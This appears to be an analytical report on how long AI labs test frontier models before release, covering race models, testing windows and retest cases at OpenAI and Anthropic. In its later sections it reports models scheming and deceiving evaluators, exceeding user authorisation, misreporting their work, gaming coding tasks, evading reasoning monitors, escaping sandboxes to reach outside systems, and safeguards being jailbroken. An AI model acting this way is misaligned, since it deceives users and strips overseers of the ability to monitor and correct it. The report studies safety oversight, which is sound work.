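Less enmity always makes the race safer, because losing hurts less. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

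More surprisingly, teams in this model are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader becomes careless if its closest rival is just behind.

Each team chooses once, however, and cannot respond to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop. Information makes this race safer because, if the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, a firm that sees its rival stop will stop too. Either firm can therefore stop first, expecting the other to follow. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, or the firms doubt that their rivals are rational, they may race until disaster strikes.

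AI companies probably know less about each other's testing than the theory requires. A rival can see the launch date but usually not how long the testers had. A company that adds two weeks of testing therefore cannot easily prove it, and its competitors cannot easily follow its example. Using a related model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden progress inside companies makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, although restraint can be in a company's own interest if the risk of disaster is high enough.

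*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, players who fear coming second race as if the danger did not exist, however large the shared catastrophe would be. A company that holds back would still suffer from a disaster caused by its rival, so its own caution protects it only partly. Much depends on whether the rival would slow down in response.

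In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate, for three competing labs, the effect of the race from the effect of harm that falls on others. When he removed the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the extra risk from racing disappeared in a scenario where full-speed development had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 69% disappeared when that chance was 25%. Averaging over both orders of removal lowered the contest's share to 65% and 44%. Gan took several inputs from a speculative scenario, chose the strength of the contest to fit an assumed racing speed, and held safety effort fixed. His results show that the race could plausibly matter as much as harm to others, but they are little help in deciding how long to test a model.

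### Is there a finish line?

The race model fits AI companies less well if nobody can win outright. Critics writing in Lawfare point out that AI competition has no finish line, that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would lock customers in. Askell and colleagues accept that late entrants can have an advantage because they can learn from the leader's research and from the market. They add that companies might still compete endlessly to stay ahead, and being early would then keep some of its value.

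*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may release a product too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because they are waiting to learn from their rivals' experiments. Which happens depends on how valuable it is to be first.

Companies in a contest without an end also deal with each other repeatedly. If one cuts its tests this year, its rivals may cut theirs next year, which gives it a reason not to start. Askell and colleagues analyse the choice by comparing four outcomes, which can be illustrated with invented payoffs. Each company gets 10 if both test properly and 4 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it gets 9 and the careful one gets 2.

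If the rival tests properly with probability p, testing is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) on average and hurrying is worth 9p + 4(1 − p). Testing is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. If customers punish a company that hurries alone, so that it gets 7 instead of 9, p only has to be above 40%. Liability and reputation can therefore help in a race even if hurrying stays profitable, because each company needs less trust in the other to choose testing.

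Trust is hard to build when testing is secret, and a company close to running out of money may not care about next year. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies want only profit. But they find this implausible as a description of real companies, and they warn that treating companies this way could help make it true.

### When safety improves the product

Some precautions make a model better as well as safer, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects trade-offs between safety and performance, but notes that some designs might improve both and that an unsafe agent is not a desirable product.

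The race model can include this. Suppose a full unit of safety reduces a team's speed by k units, so that its score is c − ks. The same reasoning as before gives a safety level of s = μ/(ken). For two hostile teams with μ = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises s from 0.5 to 1, which eliminates the danger. If safer methods made a team faster, it would choose complete safety even without a rival.

Researchers have since built models with more room for such choices. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats safety and performance as separate qualities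 of a product that one company creates and another adapts. Suitable standards for both companies can raise both safety and performance, because each company can rely on the other's contribution.

A retest falls between these cases because it delays the launch but may find ordinary faults that would annoy customers. A company would probably be more willing to retest a model that sometimes deletes users' files than one that would help a rare malicious user, even if the second fault could do more harm.

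### What to look for inside a company

The evidence should differ depending on which explanation is right. If companies test too little mainly because the harm falls on outsiders, they are likely to retest most thoroughly for faults that hurt paying customers, and less thoroughly for equally serious faults that hurt strangers. They are also likely to test longer for harm to strangers after a new liability law takes effect.

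Rewards for launching would probably lead testers to write fewer new questions, read fewer of the model's answers and spend less time on odd results, while still completing the tests that managers count. The effect would probably be smaller in a team with its own managers and no bonus tied to the launch date. Researchers have measured how deadlines and earnings targets affect safety in other industries, which gives some idea of how large such effects can be.

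If racing is why companies test too little, testing periods should be shorter when a close rival is about to launch and longer when the company has a comfortable lead. A company should also become more likely to cut its tests after seeing a rival do so.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) looked for this kind of behaviour in a game. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but increased their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, or that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

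In a further analysis of 338 participants, the clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. The experiment makes it more believable that people copy a rival's haste, but it doesn't show that AI companies do, because the players were not managing AI companies.

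In real cases, the cause will be harder to identify. A short testing window just before a rival's launch fits the race explanation, but executives with launch bonuses might have made the same decision anyway, or a well-automated test might have finished early. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart only if they knew when the testers received each launch candidate, which tests they planned, and which they left out.

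## How much time do AI labs give to safety tests?

AI companies seldom say how long their testers had with a model. Most of the public information comes from journalists who interviewed staff and testers, and from external evaluators' reports on their own work. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI, and the reported times range from six months for one model to a few days for another.

### From six months to a few days

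People who tested GPT-4 said they had six months with the model before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and found some of its concerning abilities only after two months. The Financial Times published their account in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) in April, shortly before the launch of the o3 model. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers said they now had "just days" for their evaluations, according to TechBriefly's summary of the article, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Someone testing o3 called the change "reckless".

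Other outlets repeated the story, including City AM, whose article *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* put some of the testing windows at less than a week. These reports add no evidence because they all relied on the same eight people. Eight is still a fair number of witnesses, and the outside testers among them did not work for the company they were criticising. But the six months reported for GPT-4 and the few days reported for o3 may not be comparable, because the six months seem to cover the whole review, while a person given a few days may have done only one part of the work.

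The two-month delay in finding GPT-4's concerning abilities is more informative than the total, because a tester with only a week would presumably have missed them. Testers of later models may not need two months to find the same abilities, since they know what GPT-4 could do and can look for it on the first day. They need the extra time to find abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

The evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is better because the company confirmed how long the tests took. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. Three people told the newspaper that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team agreed that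 the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them.

The team had prepared for the short testing period. It rehearsed the tests in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model arrived. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. In April the representative and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

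The team could switch to a version it had already tested instead of repairing the new one, which was a sensible way to avoid a hurried retest. But the plan depended on someone spotting the fault within the week, and the advisory group had little time to notice anything the testers had missed.

Outside testers spent several months testing earlier snapshots of GPT-4o before OpenAI spent a week testing the finished model for catastrophic risks.

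OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times published its report about o3. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o launch, so if he was right, the problem was older than that model.

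### What METR said about its own access

METR has reported some of its own testing periods, which did not consistently get shorter in 2025. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February. In April it tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini in what it called "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It used only simple scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a long task. METR expected that the models could score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out their abilities.

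METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. OpenAI must have decided to release the model some time before the launch, so the testing window was a little shorter than four weeks. It was still probably several times longer than METR's window for GPT-4.5.

METR also considered whether somewhat more advanced successors to GPT-5 could be dangerous, because a model can do harm inside a company before the public uses it. METR wrote that developers would ideally make such an assessment before or during training.

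### Testing periods in 2026

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. In those eight days it ran four tests of biological knowledge, two sets of practical tasks on a computer, and a test of whether the model refused dangerous requests. Three biologists with doctorates also questioned the checkpoints by hand for about 22 hours in total, or roughly one working day each. SecureBio did not systematically try to get past the model's safeguards, and it said it was uncertain how well they would hold against a highly motivated user.

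Two months later, evaluators had broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, the model's unedited written reasoning, and a "railfree" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the launch candidate and a railfree version of it. Neither organisation says in its summary how many days it had for testing.

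In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate it before deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 10 August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September after further evaluations. OpenAI therefore had at least three weeks for its own additional tests, but the dates don't show how much of that time outside evaluators had.

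OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists four outside organisations that tested the new model, including SecureBio, which found both improvements and regressions. He does not say when they had access to it.

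METR spent much longer at Anthropic in the same year. It worked there for 79 days, from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR was studying how quickly Anthropic's research was advancing, and no launch depended on its findings. The visit shows that a leading company can accommodate outsiders for eleven weeks, but not that it would hold back a finished model for that long.

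In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits kept them from running large evaluations before launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily and evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

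The table lists these periods, which are only roughly comparable because some run back from the release and others cover the days of access.

| Model | Tester | Reported time | What they tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | People who later spoke to the Financial Times | 6 months | Dangerous abilities | TechBriefly |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI's Preparedness team | 1 week | Catastrophic risks | Sun Journal |
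| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | From 1 week before release | An earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 (April 2025) | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Days, in some cases under a week | Misuse and other risks | TechBriefly, City AM |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | "A relatively short time" | Abilities, with simple scaffolds | TechCrunch |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | From 4 weeks before release | Risks from the model and slightly better successors | METR |
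| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Biological abilities and refusals, on two checkpoints | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Software tasks | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | SecureBio | Not stated | Biological abilities, including those of the launch candidate | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | At least 3 weeks of extra tests | Ability in cybersecurity | Help Net Security, OpenAI |
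| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | Not stated | Biological abilities | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's models and internal data (2026) | METR | 79 days | Speed of research, with no release decision at stake | Infobae |

### The companies' case for shorter tests

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in response to the Financial Times report that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a large part of the argument for that view. Before making GPT-5.6 generally available, OpenAI had human experts attack the model and ran large-scale automated tests. It called this its most extensive evaluation period yet.

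Automated tests can find faults that a few people writing questions for a week would probably miss. In one such test, OpenAI takes real conversations between users and an older model and has the new model respond instead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI, using tasks from its own employees, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one coding task in 400. Measuring a fault that rare takes thousands of tasks.

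SecureBio's results give some support to the argument that a model that has changed only slightly needs less testing. On its four knowledge tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most about nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. But the next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved a lot in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A company may therefore need to run the full tests just to find out how much a model has changed.

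Another argument is that a short final testing period may be enough to confirm what outside evaluators already know, because working on early checkpoints lets them prepare and find serious problems sooner. OpenAI also gives them some of its own results. This approach works less well when the safeguards change late. AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI said it had since fixed the problem. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

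Companies also keep watching a model after they release it. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, inside and outside the company, so that a failure in one safeguard need not lead to harm. Releasing a model in stages also gives a company the chance to improve weak safeguards before most people have access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes an initial release to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. After that limited release, SecureBio tested the model's biological safeguards and found that they refused 66% of high-risk requests, compared with over 90% for the best models.

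Learning from real users is an old idea in the industry. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He was right about many ordinary faults, such as confusing answers, which users meet often and the company can fix easily. But a single undetected case of a model helping someone with a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, and a company cannot count on its monitors to catch the first one.

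Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wants outside testing moved into the training period. He argued in July 2026 that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a clever model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in that month, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a safety evaluation, supports his point. If he is right, adding two weeks of testing just before a launch would do little about some of the worst risks, though it would still help prevent misuse by customers after the launch.

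### What a number of days leaves out

AISI's 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours each. Running 12 attempts of that length one after another would take seven and a half days, nearly all of the time SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, while running them at the same time would take less than a day. The usage limits that testers described to Axios can therefore make an otherwise ample testing period too short. Cost was a much smaller obstacle in this case, at a median of $168 per run.

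AISI had also spent five months building the simulated network, which the testing window doesn't count. OpenAI's rehearsals for GPT-4o also made its single week more useful. But preparation helps mainly with the tests a team has planned. If the model fails in an unexpected way, the testers may have to design a new test during the window.

Some tests are expensive to prepare as well as slow. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

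A shortage of staff time can limit testing even when access to a model does not. Anyone can download the models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, so an evaluator can keep them for as long as it likes. METR still spent only about one working day per model on drawing out the abilities of several of them, less than it had spent on some earlier models. If a developer gave METR an extra month of access, METR's staff would not necessarily spend that month testing the model.

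The kind of access testers get matters too. GPT-5.5 refused so many of SecureBio's protein-design tasks that the testers could conclude little from the rest. More days with the same checkpoints would mostly have produced more refusals. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the launch candidate refused a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but the railfree version attempted it and set a new record. Without that version, SecureBio would have learned whether the model would help, but much less about what it could do if somebody got past its training.

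METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the final checkpoint and gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, but the model broke the rules so often that METR could not measure its ability reliably. When METR counted rule-breaking attempts as failures, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose to over 270 hours. Running the same tasks for another week would not have settled how to count those attempts.

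A longer testing period still helps, because testers can use it to investigate odd results, write new tasks or repeat a test after a fix. But to judge a testing period, readers also need to know how many people tested the model, how many attempts they could run and whether they had the version released to the public.

### Does the record show a trend?

Testing time at OpenAI appears to have fallen sharply between GPT-4 and the launches of GPT-4o and o3. The company confirmed that testing for GPT-4o took one week, and eight people said testing time had shortened by the time of o3. The pattern after that is less clear. METR had one week of access to GPT-4.5 and four weeks to GPT-5, and SecureBio later had eight days with GPT-5.5. METR and SecureBio were doing different work, so these figures do not show that OpenAI lengthened its testing windows and then shortened them again.

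The evidence for an industry-wide fall in testing time is much weaker. Axios described a race among American companies that put testers under time pressure, but it did not list the companies or the number of days spent testing each model. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a rushed launch than about one with enough time for testing. The table includes Anthropic only because of a study unconnected to a launch and does not include Google, so it gives no reason to think that testers at either company had more or less time.

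OpenAI's contracts may help explain why so little is public about testing time. OpenAI's published sample terms require outside evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work, and also make the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator might therefore need OpenAI's permission to disclose how many days it had. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it let METR and SecureBio publish several of the testing periods in the table.

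## What have AI labs done after a safety test failed?

When a model fails a safety test, or testers have doubts about it, the developer can fix it and test it again, postpone the launch, or go ahead anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have done all three since April 2025, in five cases that are at least partly public. Most of the information comes from the companies, which have usually described the fault in more detail than the retest. Only one case has public dates for the warning, the fix and the end of retesting, and those dates come from an outside evaluator.

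### An update that felt slightly off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

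The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new version before launch, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test among those it used to approve launches. Managers gave the good scores more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision OpenAI later described as wrong.

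OpenAI could have investigated the testers' unease by asking them for examples, writing similar conversations and comparing the new version's answers with the old one's. This might have taken a few days. But OpenAI did not mention a deadline that prevented it, so the case is weak evidence of schedule pressure. The managers may simply have trusted measurements more than the testers' impressions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the update's behavior was unacceptable. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thought one likely cause was that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI went back to a version that people had already been using, it did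 not need to repair the update and retest it in a hurry.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the scores were good. In August 2025 it published sycophancy results in the system card for GPT-5, whose main model scored about a third as high for sycophancy as the latest GPT-4o. The results came from a new test of a new model, more than three months after the failure. In its May post, OpenAI did not say how many testers had doubts, how long they had spent with the update or who made the final decision.

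### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It disclosed in the system card that Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot of the model for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside the company, because of how often it deceived people when doing so would help it achieve a goal.

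Anthropic replied that it had released a different version. It already knew that early snapshots followed harmful instructions too readily when those instructions came from whoever had set the model up. It traced part of the problem to a set of training examples that its engineers had accidentally left out. After correcting the training and testing later versions itself, Anthropic concluded that it had largely fixed the problem.

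The card reports Apollo's results for the early snapshot but none for the released model, so Apollo appears not to have repeated its tests on the final version before launch. Anthropic did not publish when Apollo ran its tests or how long the repair took, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apollo could have done a second round without delaying the release.

Early access was useful because Apollo found the fault while Anthropic could still change the training. Anthropic's explanation is also plausible, since missing training examples are a specific mistake with an obvious fix. But the evidence that the fix worked came from Anthropic's own employees when the company was about to launch the model. Apollo could have checked the fix by running the same scenarios on the final version, even if it had time for only some of them.

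### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

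GPT-6.1 Astra's two main faults were that it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first, and that it did not always tell them accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests (cited in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also sometimes used outside tools when it was unsafe to, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

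These faults were hard to separate from an improvement. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence makes a model more useful when it meets an ordinary obstacle, such as a program that crashes, but more dangerous when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. OpenAI therefore probably had to teach the model which obstacles to respect, rather than solve the problem by adding a filter.

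Jain said OpenAI would look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement.

The repair itself may have taken much less time. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September and resumed it on 1 October. SecureBio received its first version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. If OpenAI began training the repaired model only after the pause, it had 25 days before outside testing started. OpenAI has not said when it discovered the faults or when it began work on GPT-6.2, so it may have started earlier.

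### Did OpenAI repeat the tests that GPT-6.1 failed?

Jain described GPT-6.1's faults without naming the tests that revealed them. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for similar faults, but the public evidence does not show whether it repeated the same tests.

OpenAI seems to have added or renamed a test called "Blocker Deception" around the time it held back GPT-6.1. The test apparently checks whether a model is honest about obstacles in its work. It appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card dated 7 October for two other models. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has no test of that name in its contents list. That card has one group of tests on obeying restrictions and another on avoiding deception, which includes a test about coding and one in which the model has a broken search tool.

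On 26 October, OpenAI also published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the 6.1 series. It includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. GPT-6.1 Terra's results can't substitute for GPT-6.1 Astra's, since two models in the same series can behave differently.

In the passages of the GPT-6.2 card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, since both give the user a misleading account of what the model has done.

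GPT-6.2 could still be a great improvement on GPT-6.1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-6 Astra left out an obstacle in 4% of reports, GPT-6.1 in 20% and GPT-6.2 in 6%. OpenAI could then reasonably say that it had fixed most of the problem and that the rest was tolerable. But if GPT-6.1's figure had been 7%, the fix would have achieved very little, and OpenAI would have released a model almost as bad as the one it had held back. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to tell which case is closer to the truth.

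Other results in the card make similar scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground if its alignment scores only stay level while its tests become more misleading. His interpretation is a good reason not to treat equal scores as proof of equally good behaviour.

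According to the card, OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering forbidden requests. It then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz says this partly solved the problem.

OpenAI's executives had commercial reasons to want GPT-6.2 out by mid-November. Bloomberg notes that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's shares began trading two days after the launch. There is no public evidence that the executives shortened a retest to meet that date.

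### SecureBio's three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

The best record of a retest comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | – |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated launch candidates | 7 |
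| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 7 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 4 |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary | 15 |

GPT-6.2 Astra has two layers of protection against biological misuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio tested the model with both layers on, with the classifiers off, and in a "railfree" version with neither.

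With the classifiers off, GPT-6.2 refused only 2.1% of requests on a benchmark about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that a user might be able to apply that help to the dangerous sequence.

OpenAI had at most a week to fix the problem after receiving the preliminary findings. SecureBio then had a week to test the new configurations and finish its report. With the classifiers off, the updated version refused 100% of requests on the same benchmark. Refusals of new requests would have been stronger evidence that the fix worked.

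In the three versions with production safeguards, classifiers blocked every request on this benchmark throughout the assessment, so an ordinary customer would have been refused even before the repair. OpenAI might have argued on that basis that the repair could wait. SecureBio argued for the repair because users might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and because OpenAI might switch the classifiers off for customers it trusted. Without the repair, those people would have faced almost no resistance from the model.

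The railfree version refused nothing and scored 69.8% on the benchmark, slightly below the 72.8% of a railfree GPT-6 Astra. Both layers matter because the model could give dangerous help if its protections failed. On a separate test of virology knowledge, the four GPT-6.2 variants that SecureBio compared scored between about 59% and 62%, excluding questions they refused. Those scores suggest that the repair changed which requests the model would answer and had little effect on what it knew.

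OpenAI had time to repair the model and get an outside retest because SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on the fourth day. If SecureBio had saved everything for its final report, OpenAI would have had four days before the launch to do both, and would have had to postpone the release, skip the outside retest or rely on the classifiers.

The summary does not describe what OpenAI changed. SecureBio says all the variants used the same underlying checkpoint, so the change may have been smaller than a new round of training. Even a narrow change can have side effects, such as making a model refuse harmless questions, and SecureBio's full assessment included a benchmark with both harmless and hazardous biology questions. It isn't public which of its own tests OpenAI repeated after the repair, or whether the company had ever planned an earlier launch.

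### Two weeks without training in August

OpenAI paused training twice, in August and September 2026, after its models got out of closed computing environments and reached outside systems without permission. Both times, the company had to test and repair the environments around its models as well as the models.

OpenAI's concern about GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity ability was a second cause of the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, and would test it more extensively before any release. Eleven days later, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had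 paused any AI development over safety concerns.

During those two weeks, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended monitoring to more of the company's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to do smaller training runs and tests first, to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say what results would be good enough. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra*.

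Individual research jobs involving Astra could continue only in environments that met OpenAI's strictest security requirements, with stronger isolation and monitoring. On 18 August, a significant number were still waiting, according to Axios' *Openai to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This kind of condition is easier to check than whether a company has "more evidence of alignment", because an engineer can see whether a job has moved to one of these environments.

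The paused work included some safety tests, since testers run models on the same research systems as everyone else. OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority when it moved work to the secure environments, which probably limited the testing time lost to the pause.

OpenAI said that meeting the new standards came at "great cost" and delayed its frontier research. Monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI also expects staff to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, OpenAI went ahead because the testers' doubts were uncertain.

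### Eleven days in September

The second pause began on 20 September after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. This was much longer than the 30 minutes in the August rule, though it isn't clear whether the system had given the alert its highest priority. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

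OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", NPR reported. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's syndicated report *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits an 11-day pause.

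A company that promises to restart when it is confident still decides for itself when to restart. But OpenAI did describe how it tested the repaired environment. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of the restricted research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI installed software patches and tightened its network restrictions. It also said the agents had not found an easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from the monitors.

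The accounts do not make clear whether the agents attacked the whole system again after the repairs and before training resumed. According to NDTV, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, said in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. This was about three weeks after the restart, though they may have found the problems and told OpenAI earlier. Their findings suggest that OpenAI's own search had missed some weaknesses, which is common in security testing.

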